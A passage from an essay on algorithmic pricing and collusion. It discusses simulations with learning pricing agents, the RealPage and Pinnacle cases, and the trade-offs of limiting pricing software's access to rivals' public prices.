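Private information about demand is a harder case. Ye's Q-learning agents earned lower profits, and customers were better off, when a third party told both agents the level of demand. When only one agent was told, and the agents were moderately patient, the other responded to its low prices during booms as if they were cheating, and the resulting price wars kept prices low. Ye concludes that limits on sharing data could weaken competition. But these agents always saw each other's past prices, and the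 third party gave them only the level of demand, whereas RealPage's customers received price recommendations based on one another's leases.

### Should software lose access to public prices?

A rule aimed at the behaviour in the simulations would have to restrict automated access to rivals' public prices. Its main advantage is that an authority could check what data the software receives, without having to prove an agreement or work out what an agent had learned. The experiments with hidden prices and language-model sellers suggest that such a rule could lower prices, and it would also stop simple software from following a rival's current price. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on another landlord, Pinnacle, the U.S. Department of Justice reasons that landlords compete harder when they can't use each other's private data. The same reasoning could apply to public prices where sellers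 use them mainly to coordinate.

But customers need those prices too. If websites blocked all automated visitors, they would also block comparison tools, which helped lower prices in Germany and Israel. A rule that restricted only sellers' pricing software would protect those tools, but sellers could then collect prices from the comparison sites. The rule would therefore have to cover all the data the software uses, whatever its source.

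Enforcing this rule would be expensive. The RealPage settlement covers one company with three products, and it requires a monitor, a compliance officer, annual certification and access to code. Online sellers alone use software from many more companies. Sellers could also get around the rule, for example by having an employee type a rival's price into the software. An authority might catch large vendors but miss many small shops, and the Melbourne petrol case shows that prices can rise when only some sellers lose information.

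Quick price matching also has benefits. If one shop cuts the price of a kettle from £50 to £45, another shop's software can match it within the hour, so that shop's customers also pay less. Without the software, they might pay £50 for another week. But as with other software that follows a rival's price, quick matching gives the first shop less reason to make the cut.

In the United States, such a rule might also face the constitutional objection that stopped part of New York's law. The decision on that law concerned a vendor's recommendations to landlords. A limit on the data that a seller's own software may use might raise a different question, since that software need not recommend anything to another business.

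A narrower rule could apply only to markets with a few large sellers, where an authority could check all of them. The higher margins in small German petrol markets are a reason to focus on such markets. An authority could first test the rule in some local markets, provided it restricted every seller there and left customers' price information unchanged.
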